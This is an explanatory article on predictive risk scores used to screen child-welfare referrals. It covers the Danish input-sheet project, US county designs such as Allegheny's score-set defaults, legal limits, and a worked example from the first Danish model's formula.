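# Risk scores for social workers: decision support, decision making and the input sheet

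## Risk scores in child welfare and the Danish input sheet

Child welfare agencies often receive more reports about children than they can investigate, and some give their social workers a computed risk score to help them choose which to investigate. The score, commonly from 1 to 10 or from 1 to 20, ranks a child's estimated risk against that of other reported children. It comes from a predictive risk model, a statistical model that analyses patterns in historical administrative records (Eiermann et al., *Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores*). Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced such a tool in August 2016 after two years of preparation (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, 2017).

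A Danish research project inspired by Allegheny's tool paired the risk score with an input sheet, a page listing the values the model used for the child. A social worker, perhaps together with the family, could check the sheet for wrong or missing facts and challenge the score. No Danish municipality has used the tool to decide a case. Researchers tried an early version on about 200 referrals that social workers had already handled, and later work used fictional cases.

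### From referral to decision

A referral is a report of concern about a child that an agency must assess. Articles in English usually translate the Danish term, *underretning*, as "notification". According to Ankestyrelsen, the Danish appeals board, people can make a referral by telephone or in writing, and can do so anonymously. Public employees must make one when they are worried about a child's well-being. *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making* (Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues, 2024) reports that schools made 22.5% of Danish referrals in 2018, health institutions 17.2%, and the police and courts 9.6%. The yearly total rose from 93,064 in 2015 to 120,870 in 2018. The 2018 total is more than one referral for every ten children in the country, though some children were referred several times. Ankestyrelsen's report *Underretninger på børne-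 og ungeområdet* shows that referrals from every type of sender rose again from 2022 to 2023.

In the United States, the agency's screening decision is whether to investigate a referral ("screen it in") or not ("screen it out"). The field experiment *Better Together?* (2025) describes workers who have minutes to decide and little information beyond the caller's concern and the family's history with the agency. Most children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that the agency did not investigate.

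Danish law requires the municipality to judge, within 24 hours of receiving a referral, whether the child's health or development is in danger and whether the child needs urgent help. If there is no acute danger, a social worker then assesses risk more broadly, and any further investigation must finish within four months. The investigation may end in no action, preventive services such as a personal counsellor or support for the parents, or removal, which means placing the child outside the home.

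TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter, a child research centre at Aarhus University, was a partner in the Danish project. Its *Projektbeskrivelse for forskningsprojektet Underretninger i fokus* explains that facts about a child and family are scattered across several computer systems. A worker short of time may miss a decisive detail, and two workers may weigh the same details differently. The argument for a tool is that a computer can go through the same fields in the same way every time.

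### How past referrals become a score

The project built more than one model. The best documented is the later one, which Rosholm and colleagues trained on referrals from April 2016 to December 2017.

A model needs a recorded outcome to predict, and no register records maltreatment as such. Modellers therefore use a proxy outcome, an event that stands in for maltreatment. Rosholm and colleagues chose removal within four months of the referral. Other studies have used child deaths, but these are too rare in Denmark for a model to learn from. Five children died by homicide in 2019, whereas removal followed 3.6% of referrals. Because caseworkers make the removal decisions, the model learns what caseworkers have done, including their mistakes, and a maltreated child whom nobody removed counts as a negative case. Rosholm and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot claim to predict maltreatment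 directly. They add that retraining such a model on later decisions could make it look more accurate without making it better at detecting maltreatment.

The researchers started with 195,639 referrals and dropped those about unborn children, young people over 17 and children they could not follow in the registers. This left 173,044 referrals concerning 90,644 children. For each referral they assembled facts that a caseworker may lawfully use, including earlier referrals, services and removals, the ages of parents and siblings, who lives with whom, and how often the household has moved. They left out sex and ethnicity because Danish law would require a working tool to exclude them. A second, larger set of inputs added register data on things such as health, school performance, income and criminal records, some of which caseworkers cannot see.

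The researchers tried four statistical methods. The simplest, logistic regression, adds up weighted inputs. XGBoost, which they came to prefer, builds a long series of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by earlier trees. They trained each method on 70% of the referrals and tested it on the other 30%. They kept all of a mother's children in the same group so that the test data would not include siblings of children in the training data.

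For each test referral, the model produces a probability of removal within four months. The researchers sorted these 52,649 probabilities from lowest to highest and divided them into ten equal groups, called deciles, numbered 1 to 10. A referral's risk score is the number of its decile.

### What a score of 10 means

A score of 10 means that the estimate is in the highest tenth, not that removal is certain or even likely. About 18% of the test referrals with a score of 10 led to removal within four months, more than five times the rate of 3.35% for all test referrals. For scores of 5 or below, the rate was close to zero.

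Low and medium scores need the same care. When the inputs were open to caseworkers, 73% of the referrals that led to removal within four months had a score of 9 or 10, and 27% had a score of 8 or lower.

A rank also depends on the comparison group. Danish authorities have mostly placed older teenagers outside the home, so an unadjusted score tends to rise with age for reasons that may have little to do with maltreatment. To correct for this, the project computes the deciles separately by age, as Villumsen, Rosholm and colleagues (2024) describe in *Ethical considerations in research when building predictive risk modelling*. A 10 then places a child in the top tenth of referred children of a similar age, so a 10 for a three-year-old and a 10 for a sixteen-year-old can correspond to quite different probabilities. The 18% comes from deciles across all ages and may not hold for either child.

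The usual measure of how well a model ranks children is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen child whom the authorities removed than to a randomly chosen child whom they did not. Guessing would give 50%. The four-month XGBoost model reached 85.9% with the inputs available to caseworkers and 87.3% with the full register data. Logistic regression reached 83.9% with the caseworkers' inputs. A version cut down to seven inputs still reached about 82%, and six of the seven concerned the family's recent referrals, services and removals, so much of the ranking depends on the family's previous contact with the authorities.

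A high AUC is compatible with an 18% removal rate. Because removal is rare, even if a model orders most pairs correctly, most children in its top tenth will stay at home. The AUC also measures only how well the model distinguishes children who are removed from those who are not. Villumsen and colleagues at one point describe the 86% as the model's ability to tell maltreatment from non-maltreatment, which the figure doesn't show, but their next sentence interprets it correctly.

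Rosholm and colleagues also examined outcomes other than removal. Using the full register data, they compared referrals scoring 9 or 10 with those scoring 1 or 2 and found 8.4 times the odds of a criminal charge in 2018 and 5.9 times the odds of victimisation. Similar patterns appeared among children for whom the authorities had not intervened within four months, so the disruption of a removal cannot explain them. This is fair evidence that the score tracks hardship, but weaker evidence that it tracks maltreatment, because, as the researchers note, such events are not always directly linked to it.

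The article claims that a model could catch cases that caseworkers miss. Among test referrals with no intervention in the first four months, 15.2% led to one in the following eight months, and the article counts these as caseworkers' errors. Its introduction reports that more than 60% of them had risk scores in the top two deciles, but its results support that share only for later removals. For later interventions of any kind, the share is about 30%, compared with the 20% that random scores would give. A later intervention also does not prove an earlier error, since a family's situation can get worse in six months.

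### The Danish project from 2018 to 2024

VIA University College led the project with the Aarhus centre, and the foundation TrygFonden funded it. The partners called it *Underretninger i fokus* ("Notifications in focus"). They wanted to know whether a score could give social workers a better basis for assessing referrals, and how workers and families would experience it.

According to TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Baggrund for juridiske analyser* (2022), social workers in the municipalities of Silkeborg and Hjørring tested the first model on about 200 referrals between November 2018 and February 2019. They applied it only after they had finished handling the referrals, so that it could not affect any family. Some workers revised their own risk ratings after seeing the score.

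That first model differed from the one described above, and the AUC values of 85.9% and 87.3% do not apply to it. A policy brief that the Crown Princess Mary Center at the University of Copenhagen published in November 2023 describes how the developers built it. They trained it on 120,000 referrals from 2014 and 2015, and counted a child as maltreated if, within six months, the child was placed outside the home, received a severe new referral, or was the subject of a "severe" intervention by social services. Two researchers who co-wrote the brief had audited the model and found, among other faults, that age alone could raise a child's score.

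For the later model, the team planned a second pilot, this time in real casework, followed by a randomised trial linking workers' decisions to outcomes for the children and families. Neither took place. Legal criticism in February 2020 led to a pause for outside reviews, and in June 2022 the team abandoned plans to test the model on actual cases within the project. TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Notat om ændringer i projekt Underretninger i fokus* (2022) explains that independent legal experts had raised doubts, and a new Children's Act was due before anyone could resolve them.

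The project description that followed this decision gives the predicted outcome as placement within twelve months. Rosholm and colleagues use four months, and Villumsen and colleagues use 120 days and report the same 85.9% accuracy. This figure is therefore for the four-month version and may not carry over to a twelve-month model.

Other Danish attempts had similar problems. Ratner and Jørgensen count four trials of algorithms in services for vulnerable children and young people. Each has either closed, because it lacked a legal basis and had poor precision, or continued under limits that prevent its use on real cases.

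Instead of the trial, the researchers ran what they called a sandbox experiment, in which social workers encountered the tool in a simulated setting. *Lessons learned from a sandbox experiment* (Nirmalarajan and Berg, 2024) lists its parts: vignettes (short invented case descriptions), 388 questionnaires, four workshops with 17 participants in all, and a study of documents. The same two researchers published a short reflection on the project, *Predictive risk modelling in child and family welfare*, in February 2025 and a longer article on the sandbox method, *Playing it safe?*, that May, both in *European Social Work Research*. Nirmalarajan added a conference paper in July. Aalborg University records the project as finished at the end of 2024. This kind of experiment can show how social workers understand a score and what worries them about it, but only a trial on real referrals could have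 measured whether the score or the sheet changes what happens to children.

### A score that supports and a score that decides

In the project's final design, the social worker sees a whole number from 1 to 10 and a sheet listing the exact value of every input for the case. The screen also shows which inputs raised or lowered the estimate. The model does not recommend any action. TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter advises against tying fixed decision rules to particular scores because, it argues, the social worker will always have more information than the tool. The researchers intended the page to be visible in meetings with families so that parents could also point out errors or circumstances that the model did not include.

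The published accounts do not make clear whether the score uses information from the current referral. Villumsen and colleagues write that the score draws only on history, not on the contents of the current referral. Rosholm and colleagues, however, include the sender, the type of concern and its severity among the inputs that caseworkers may use. Both statements can be true only if "contents" means the written account and not these coded fields. An agency that copied the design would have to resolve this, because a worker who believes that the score ignores the current concern will weigh that concern in addition to the score, and may count it twice.

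The arrangement is meant for decision support, in which the score is one source of information and a person decides. In decision making by score, the score settles the outcome. An agency can adopt this openly, for instance with a rule that every referral scoring 10 leads to an investigation. An agency can also drift into this without a rule, if workers defer to the score without considering whether it is right for the case. Rosholm and colleagues warn that too much trust in the algorithm could lead caseworkers to overlook relevant facts that it does not capture, and they would allow it only as a secondary tool for workers with suitable training.

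Villumsen and colleagues are more confident, arguing that it is impossible to base a decision solely on the model because the score leaves out the current referral. This does not follow, because a worker with a heavy caseload can still rely on the score alone, even though the omission is a good reason to look further. Whether a tool supports decisions or makes them depends on how people use it, which a project description cannot guarantee. One clue is how often workers override the score, meaning they make a decision that departs from what it indicates. If they never do, they have stopped checking it, because the score is sometimes wrong: the model gives 27% of the eventual removals a score of 8 or lower.

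## Choosing how far the score may bind the decision

The four US agencies discussed below all state that people, not the score, make the decision. Their freedom to decide depends on the rule for departing from the score: who may do it, how long it takes and whether they must give a reason. The table lists five possible rules, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Rule | Who can depart from the score | Cost of departing | Example |
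|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors and quality reviewers use the score, and no decision depends on it | Everyone | None | Los Angeles County |
| Workers may look at the score | The worker | None | None of the four |
| Workers must look at the score before they record a decision | The worker or team | Small: a click on the screen, or a manager's review | Oregon (2019 design), Douglas County |
| The score sets a default decision | A supervisor | A written justification | Allegheny County |
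| The score settles the outcome | Nobody, short of an appeal or a new rule | High | None of the four |

### Los Angeles County: a flag for supervisors

Los Angeles County keeps its model out of the screening decision. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, by Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, describes a pilot that began in three regional offices in August 2021. The model runs overnight on investigations that are already open. If an investigation ranks in the top 10% for predicted risk of foster care placement within two years, and at least one child is 10 or younger, a management report that supervisors already use labels it "enhanced support". Nobody sees the numerical score, and other investigations carry no label.

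The department suggests what a supervisor might do about a flag, such as going through the family's records with the social worker before the first visit, or consulting a senior manager at the start of the investigation. Supervisors don't need permission or a written justification to skip these steps. The main advantage is that a mistaken flag leads to some extra attention rather than an unnecessary investigation. California's social services department had advised against using a model at any specific decision point, so the county placed the flag between two of them. FREOPP, a US think tank that favours such tools, reports that the county has since extended the pilot to all its offices.

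The flag comes too late to correct a mistake at the hotline. It seems intended for supervisors, but everyone working on the investigation can see it, including the social worker who visits the family. Allegheny County and Douglas County both hide their scores from investigators, Douglas County partly because it was concerned that a score could interfere with an investigator's clinical judgement. An agency has to decide who sees the score separately from how far it binds decisions, because a score can affect how a worker sees a family even when no decision depends on it.

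Los Angeles also uses the model for quality review. Staff sample closed investigations of Black children whom the model had rated as low risk, where nobody had alleged physical or sexual abuse and the investigation had confirmed no allegation. They examine whether the hotline could safely have referred the family to a community service instead. The review comes too late to affect those families, but it can expose screening habits that the department should change.

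### Scores that workers may or must look at

If looking at the score is optional, a worker can ignore it without penalty. This suits experienced staff who already know the family's record. But two families with the same record may get different treatment because only one family's worker looked at the score.

Staff who have to produce a score may still differ in how often they use it. In a survey from February 2017, six months after Allegheny County introduced its tool, only 11% of call screeners always used the score to inform their recommendations, and another 28% almost always did (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Frequently-Asked Questions*, 2019).

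In the design that Oregon's Department of Human Services (Oregon DHS) published in November 2019, a screener entered the details of the call and then saw two scores from 1 to 4 for each child. One ranked the chance of removal within two years if the agency investigated, and the other ranked the chance of a new investigation if it did not. The screener had to confirm having reviewed the scores but was then free to decide. The published design mentions no extra step for a screener who disagreed.

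This rule gives every worker the same information and takes only a few seconds, but a click does not show that the worker thought about the score. Oregon DHS also had the opposite worry, that workers might feel pressure to follow a score despite clear evidence against it, or might collect less information because they relied on it. It chose four broad levels partly to keep workers from inventing their own cut-offs for different kinds of children.

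The Associated Press reported in June 2022 that Oregon would stop using the tool at the end of that month and that officials expected the replacement process to produce more racially equitable decisions. Oregon DHS had already set different cut-offs for different racial and ethnic groups to bring the model's error rates closer together. On the department's own scale, where 1 means equal error rates, the result improved from 0.43 to 0.76. The reported reason for dropping the tool was fairness between groups, so Oregon's decision is weak evidence on whether compulsory viewing works. StateScoop still listed Oregon as a user of such models in December 2025, apparently in error.

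Douglas County, Colorado, introduced its score in February 2019 alongside a randomised trial. A team of at least one supervisor and two caseworkers discusses most referrals there. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) reports that the team first decides in the usual way, then sees a score from 1 to 20 and can change its decision. Trainers told staff that no score requires a particular response.

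In Douglas County, the plan is for the intake manager or an administrator to review the case if a team wants to screen out a referral with a high score. A team that wants to investigate a referral with a low score can do so without prior review, although managers planned to look back at such cases from time to time. Reviewing high-scoring referrals before they are screened out takes little of the team's time and catches the error that the county fears most. But teams could also learn from it that investigating is the easier choice.

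Staff under pressure can fail to follow a rule that they consult the score. Allegheny's screeners must generate a score before they finalise a decision. In late 2017, when they were short of staff and facing more calls than usual, they began sorting referrals into piles by apparent seriousness before running the tool. A week or two later, some referrals in the "likely not serious" pile turned out to have high scores. Frontline managers had not reported the problem, and the county admits that it was lucky to notice.

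### Allegheny County: a default that a supervisor can reverse

Of the four, Allegheny has gone furthest in letting the score bind the decision. For some scores, its software fills in the screening decision in advance, and a supervisor who disagrees has to change it. The county has revised this rule over time.

| Period | Investigate by default | Do not investigate by default |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, August 2016 to November 2018 | Score of 18 or higher for placement risk | No such rule |
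| Version 2, from November 2018 | Score of 18 to 20, with any child under 16 | Score of 1 to 10, with all children 12 or older |
| Rule in April 2024 | Score of 18 to 20, with any child under 16 | Score of 1 to 12, with all children 7 or older |

The default to investigate has hardly changed since 2018, but the default not to investigate now covers many more children. The rule described in 2019 left the decision on a referral about an eight-year-old with a score of 12 entirely to staff. Under the rule that Allegheny County Department of Human Services described in April 2024, the software marks the same referral for no investigation unless a supervisor intervenes. The county's current web page, also called *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as a support for professional judgement and gives no thresholds, so the 2024 rule appears to be the latest with published numbers.

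The names of these rules can mislead. Supervisors could always reverse the first version's default if they documented their reasons, even though the county called it a "mandatory screen-in" and an older web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, stated that calls with the highest scores "must be investigated". From December 2016 to November 2018, the agency investigated 61% of referrals with a "mandatory" score, compared with 47% of those in the next category down and 31% of those in the lowest.

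The county's case for a default starts with the decisions staff made before the tool existed. They screened out about a quarter of the referrals that the model would later place in the highest risk group, and investigated 48% of those in the lowest. Only 1% of those low-risk investigations led to placement within two years. A default makes supervisors explain any departure from it, and managers can review the explanations. It may also change decisions. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) found a substantial rise in investigations among children under Version 2's high-risk default, although other policies changed at the same time. In 2019, however, the county wrote that the defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model", and it was considering a stronger rule.

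There are several arguments against such a default. Accepting it takes no effort, while reversing it takes a supervisor's time and a written reason, and this imbalance grows when the office is busy. A supervisor who reverses a high-risk default also takes a personal risk, because if the child later comes to harm, the file will show who overruled the warning. Glaberson (2026), in *Data and Automation in the Family Policing System*, applies the idea of a "moral crumple zone" to child welfare, where a junior person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Her question about who gets crushed is a fair one to ask any agency that relies on individual supervisors to catch the model's errors.

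The default not to investigate needs even more care, because when an agency wrongly closes a referral, nobody visits the family and the error may stay hidden until someone reports the child again. If the agency investigates unnecessarily, the investigator usually finds out.

Two details of Allegheny's design affect what supervisors can judge. The score for a referral is the highest score of any child on it, including siblings nobody has described as victims, so one sibling's record can trigger the default for the whole household. When a default applies, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" or "low-risk protocol" instead of the number, so they cannot tell a borderline 18 from a 20.

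### Why the family's history cannot answer the legal question

The legal test for an investigation is whether what the caller describes in the new report would, if true, meet the law's definition of abuse, neglect or danger. A model built on past records usually predicts whether the child will be removed from home instead.

Suppose two people call about the same child on the same morning. One has seen a parent beat the child with a belt. The other complains that the child plays outside without a coat. The family's record is the same for both calls, so a model that uses only the record gives both the same score. The law may require an investigation after the first call and provide no grounds for one after the second. Any threshold the agency sets will treat both calls the same way, so the agency will get one of them wrong.

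According to Vaithianathan and colleagues, Douglas County's trainers told staff that the score reflects nothing about the current allegations, and that a high score does not mean the allegations meet the threshold for opening a case. The model does use a few facts about the new referral, such as the number of alleged victims, but not the kind of harm alleged.

Adding the allegation as an input helps only in part. Allegheny first left it out, reasoning that screeners could weigh it themselves, then added it in Version 2 because staff asked for it and trusted the score more when it was included. Oregon and Los Angeles also used the type of allegation. With this input, the two calls could receive different scores, but the allegation would be one of a hundred or more inputs, and the score would still be a forecast of removal. A grave allegation against a family with no record could still score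 lower than a trivial one against a family with a long record.

Glaberson, who directs research and advocacy at Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology, makes a similar objection to Allegheny's tool. She argues that screeners need to know whether a child is at imminent risk of serious harm today, whereas the original models estimated how likely the family was to be reported again or separated. Supporters reply that the score isn't meant to be used alone. The *Predictive Risk Model FAQ*, an unsigned document on the website of North Carolina's legislature, explains that hotline and safety assessments deal with new information while the model adds historical patterns. This is a good answer if the score only informs the decision, but a weaker one if the score sets a default, because a default turns a forecast based largely on history into a provisional answer to the legal question.

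A binding score can go wrong when, for example, a teacher reports that a ten-year-old has described sexual abuse at home and the agency has never dealt with the family. With so little on record, the score will probably be low, or there may be none. Allegheny produces no score when it holds only basic details, such as age and address, for everyone involved, which was true of about 10% of referrals in April 2017. If the score is 12 or lower and there is no younger child in the home, Allegheny's 2024 thresholds indicate no investigation.

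Pennsylvania law separately protects this child by requiring the county to investigate every report that meets the state's criteria for "child protective services", whatever the score. The defaults govern only the remaining "general protective services" reports, which made up about 82% of referrals after the county introduced the tool, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023). The screener's choice between the two categories therefore matters more than the score. If the screener wrongly classifies the teacher's report as general protective services, the default will favour closing it.

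In the second case, neighbours and schools have reported a family many times over the years, and a new caller complains that the fifteen-year-old son is rude and stays out late. Nothing in the call meets the legal threshold, but the score is 19. Allegheny's model counts earlier reports, even unconfirmed ones, until state rules require their deletion. The software marks the referral for investigation, and a supervisor who applies the legal test instead must justify that in writing.

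This resembles the county's own explanation of why supervisors so often reversed the high-risk default. Many of the children with the highest scores were older, and the allegations did not strike staff as abuse or neglect. Hospital data showed that these children faced a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm, so the county did not conclude that the scores were wrong. It suggested finding the children help outside the child welfare system.

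That seems a better response than a stricter default. A high score can be a good reason to offer help without being a lawful reason to investigate, and an agency that can only investigate or close the file will be tempted to treat it as both. Douglas County also noticed that an investigator who has not seen the score may not understand why the team sent them to look into a harmless-sounding complaint, and may then miss the chance to offer services.

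The safest order is to apply the legal test first and use the score only where the law leaves the agency a choice. The agency should never close a report that meets the test because the score is low, or accept one that fails it because the score is high. In Denmark, the 24-hour assessment could serve as the first step.

### If the score settled the outcome

A fully binding score would be quick and would treat families with the same inputs in the same way. The public could debate the threshold openly, and no worker could make an exception out of prejudice or favouritism.

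A binding score would also prevent workers from making exceptions for good reasons, and such exceptions might often be needed. In Los Angeles, 56.9% of the children in the top 10% of investigations by risk score entered foster care within two years, so a rule that treated every flag as a correct prediction would be wrong about more than four in ten flagged children. Only 40.8% of all the children who entered care had been flagged.

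Automation is more tempting for low scores. Of 144,166 children in Oregon's historical data, about 21,600 would have received the lowest removal score, and screeners had sent about 7,350 of them for investigation. A binding rule would have spared those families an investigation, but it would also have closed every referral in the lowest-score group, in which about 216 children were later removed. Some agencies might accept that trade-off, although removals are only a proxy for maltreatment. A default that supervisors can override avoids most of the same investigations and still lets a supervisor send a case like the teacher's report for investigation.

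### The federal brief of March 2026

The US government is now encouraging more agencies to face these choices. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, published an issue brief on March 5, 2026, after a December 2025 roundtable with representatives of 21 state and local agencies. ACF's *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) argues that the manual questionnaires most agencies use to assess risk are slow, prone to error and poor at prediction, and that predictive models are more accurate and consistent and require less work. It cites randomised trials and other studies as evidence that the models could improve child safety, save time and reduce disparities.

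Some evidence supports the claim about accuracy, at least for predicting what the child welfare system will do. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites a California study that compared a model with the manual tool in use there. Of the 7% of children the model rated highest risk, 74.9% later entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group the manual tool rated highest. Researchers who had built Allegheny's model co-wrote the study.

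The key points give little guidance on how far a score should bind the decision. They list hotline screening alongside the supervision of open investigations, quality reviews and staffing, and don't distinguish between a score that advises and one that sets a default. FREOPP reports that the brief repeatedly calls for models to support professional decisions, not replace them. Allegheny describes its tool in much the same words, and that tool has defaults in both directions, so the principle excludes little except a fully binding score.

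Critics question whether prediction is the right thing to fund. Glaberson, speaking in June 2026 about the federal push in general, objected that the administration was paying for predictive tools while cutting supportive funding and regulation. She asked whether the money would do more good if agencies spent it on addressing causes such as poverty and poor housing. Linda Spears, president of the Child Welfare League of America, was milder, saying in Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) that such a tool can be useful but "will not fix all of the things that contribute to poor decisionmaking", especially during a staffing crisis. ACF partly agrees. In an internal report quoted by Route Fifty, it cautions that the tools cannot substitute for a strong workforce, and that agencies need to check whether the tools work and be open about how they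 work.

ACF has since awarded $6 million to 10 jurisdictions for pilots. Any that use a score at the hotline will have to write their own rules for departing from it.

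## What the input sheet should show and what it can reveal

A social worker who wants to go against a score, or explain it to a family, needs to know which facts produced it. The Danish researchers designed the input sheet for this purpose, but only after their first pilot. TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Mitigerende foranstaltninger* (2021), an annex to the project's data protection assessment, records that workers in the 2018–19 pilot got no detailed explanation of the score. The researchers considered this less risky because the workers had already finished handling the cases.

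For the second pilot, they planned to add an overview of all the data behind the score and an index of the kinds of information that had raised or lowered it. They expected these additions to make workers less likely to accept a score uncritically and more likely to notice mistakes in the data or the algorithm. The second pilot never took place, so no worker has used the sheet on a real referral.

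### The values behind the score

The main part of the sheet is the list of exact values, because a worker can check "two earlier referrals in the past 90 days" against the case file, but not a label such as "high recent contact".

An input sheet can be too long to check in full. The first Danish model had nine inputs, but the later version in the 2021 annex had 126, covering the child's age and house moves, the new referral, the child's earlier referrals, services and placements, the same history for siblings, and basic facts about the parents. A worker who has 24 hours to judge a referral will not check each of 126 lines, so the sheet could show the nonzero entries at the top and the full list underneath.

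A smaller model would help more. The researchers tried one by letting a simpler statistical method choose the most useful inputs and training XGBoost on those alone, which lowered the AUC by only 0.25%. They rejected this version because the selection might, for example, keep the input for living with a single father but drop the one for living with a single mother. That is a fair objection to automatic selection, but the researchers could have kept or dropped such pairs together. A sheet that people can read in full seems to justify the slightly lower AUC.

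The Danish project descriptions say that the sheet will show the values and their influence on the score, but they don't mention the source or date of each value. An agency that copies the design should add both. The date matters because counts over a fixed period change as time passes. A referral from 95 days ago is no longer in the 90-day count but is still in the 180-day count, so a score can change between Monday and Friday even if nothing has happened to the family. The worker needs the source to know where to correct a mistake. TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter expected that errors could occur when the software loaded a new referral or fetched records from the municipality's databases. Before the pilot, the researchers worked with the municipalities' data warehouses to make sure that each input had the same definition there as in the national registers.

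The sheet should also give the model's version. The model does not change while it is in use, so the same inputs always produce the same score. Villumsen and colleagues point out that anyone who knows the version can reconstruct an old score, though this works only if the agency also keeps the inputs. The researchers planned to advise municipalities to file the score together with its basis.

### Missing values and misleading zeros

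XGBoost can calculate a score even when some inputs are missing. Villumsen and colleagues call this a very attractive feature, but it also means that a score from a half-empty record looks the same as one from a full record. Rosholm and colleagues instead replaced each missing value with the median, or middle value, from the training data. A sheet that printed only the numbers used in the calculation might then show a father aged 32 when the municipality had no information about the father. The sheet should mark the value as missing and show what the software put in its place.

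A zero on the input sheet can mislead a worker more than a blank. In the version of the model limited to caseworkers' data, the history of referrals, services and removals comes only from the municipality that received the new referral. The researchers' fuller dataset covered the child's contact with every Danish municipality. In the limited version, a family that moved last year could therefore have a long record in its previous municipality but show only zeros on the sheet. A check for missing data would not catch this, because no field is empty. "No earlier referrals recorded in this municipality" is more accurate than "Earlier referrals: 0". Showing the number of house moves, which is also an input, would give the worker a reason to call the previous municipality.

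### What the model leaves out

The sheet needs a fixed list of what the calculation leaves out, above all the written account in the new referral. The 2021 annex counts information about the new referral among the model's inputs, and the register data for each new referral included its date, its type and up to 16 coded reasons for concern. So in that version the score was affected by the codes but not by the caller's own words. The sheet should print the codes and state next to them that the text does not affect the score. A worker can then see whether the coding has reduced a detailed allegation to a general category.

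The list of omissions should also include the prose notes in the family's file, which caseworkers can read but the model does not use. The tool also does not combine records from different municipal departments, according to TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Kort projektbeskrivelse for forskningsprojektet Underretninger i Fokus* (2022), so a family should not assume that the score reflects information held by, for instance, the employment office. The researchers deliberately left out sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. The sheet should list these separately, because a parent who asks whether the family's background affected the score should be told that the model does not use these factors as inputs, but that other inputs may be correlated with them.

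### Contributions in the first Danish model

The input sheet needs to show each input's contribution as well as its value, because the values alone do not show which inputs mattered. A contribution is the amount by which an input raised or lowered the estimate relative to a reference case. The first Danish model is a good example because anyone can calculate its contributions by hand.

The model starts from 0.1175, its estimate for a child who is average on all nine inputs. For each input, it subtracts the average from the child's value and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the value usually varies between children. It then multiplies this standardised value by the input's weight to get the input's contribution. The estimate is 0.1175 plus all nine contributions.

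| Input | Weight | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's age in years | 0.0541 | 9.6308 | 4.8251 |
| Earlier referrals, past 90 days | 0.0122 | 0.4919 | 1.0475 |
| Earlier referrals, past 180 days | 0.0472 | 0.7724 | 1.4455 |
| Referral concerns a crime by the child | 0.0068 | 0.0130 | 0.1131 |
| Referral concerns violence or sexual abuse against the child | 0.0212 | 0.0208 | 0.1428 |
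| Referral concerns parental substance abuse | 0.0245 | 0.0616 | 0.2403 |
| Preventive services, past 180 days | 0.0116 | 0.0306 | 0.1790 |
| Placements, past year | −0.0002 | 0.0251 | 0.1777 |
| Placements, past five years | 0.0094 | 0.0680 | 0.3364 |

Nine cut-offs turn the estimate into a score. Estimates up to 0.0094 give a 1, those between 0.1103 and 0.1312 a 6, those between 0.1450 and 0.1863 an 8, and anything above 0.2367 a 10.

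In their audit of this model, *Failing Our Youngest*, Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024) applied the formula to invented children, including a newborn with a single referral, about the parents' substance abuse, and a 17-year-old who has never been referred. The table below breaks their results into contributions and adds a two-year-old with no recorded history.

| | Newborn, parental substance abuse | 17-year-old, no history | Two-year-old, no history |
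|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.1175 | 0.1175 | 0.1175 |
| Age | −0.1080 | +0.0826 | −0.0856 |
| Referrals, past 90 days | +0.0059 | −0.0057 | −0.0057 |
| Referrals, past 180 days | +0.0074 | −0.0252 | −0.0252 |
| Parental substance abuse | +0.0957 | −0.0063 | −0.0063 |
| Other five inputs together | −0.0077 | −0.0077 | −0.0077 |
| Estimate | 0.111 | 0.155 | −0.013 |
| Score | 6 | 8 | 1 |

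The newborn depends completely on parents who may be unable to provide care, yet scores two points lower than a teenager with no recorded problems. The gap is due to the 17-year age difference, which adds 0.19 to the teenager's estimate, more than the entire referral adds to the newborn's. If the newborn were 17 and all else stayed the same, the estimate would be 0.301 and the score 10. A referral about parental substance abuse raises the estimate by about as much as being nine years older does.

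Hansen and colleagues set both of the newborn's referral counts to 1, counting the new referral itself, although the documentation defines these inputs as earlier referrals. With both counts at zero, the estimate falls to 0.067 and the score to 4, which makes the contrast with the teenager even greater. An input sheet can expose this kind of discrepancy, because anyone who read "earlier referrals: 1" about a baby with no earlier referrals would see that something was wrong.

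If the counts exclude the new referral, the 17-year-old could be a real case. An agency would not score a child whom nobody had referred, but a first referral about truancy would leave all nine inputs as they are in the table, and the score would still be 8.

### The two-year-old who scored 1

During the pilot, the tool gave a score of 1 to a two-year-old referred on suspicion of neglect. The social worker had rated the child's risk at 9 and kept that rating. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the score must have come from the child's age alone, because any other entry would have raised it to at least 2.

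The arithmetic supports them. With every count at zero, the estimate for a two-year-old is about −0.013, which gives a score of 1. (A negative probability makes no sense, but this type of formula can produce one.) Counting one referral would raise the estimate to about 0.031 and the score to 2, so the tool had not counted the new referral. It also could not take account of the concern itself, because neglect is not one of the three types of referral in the formula.

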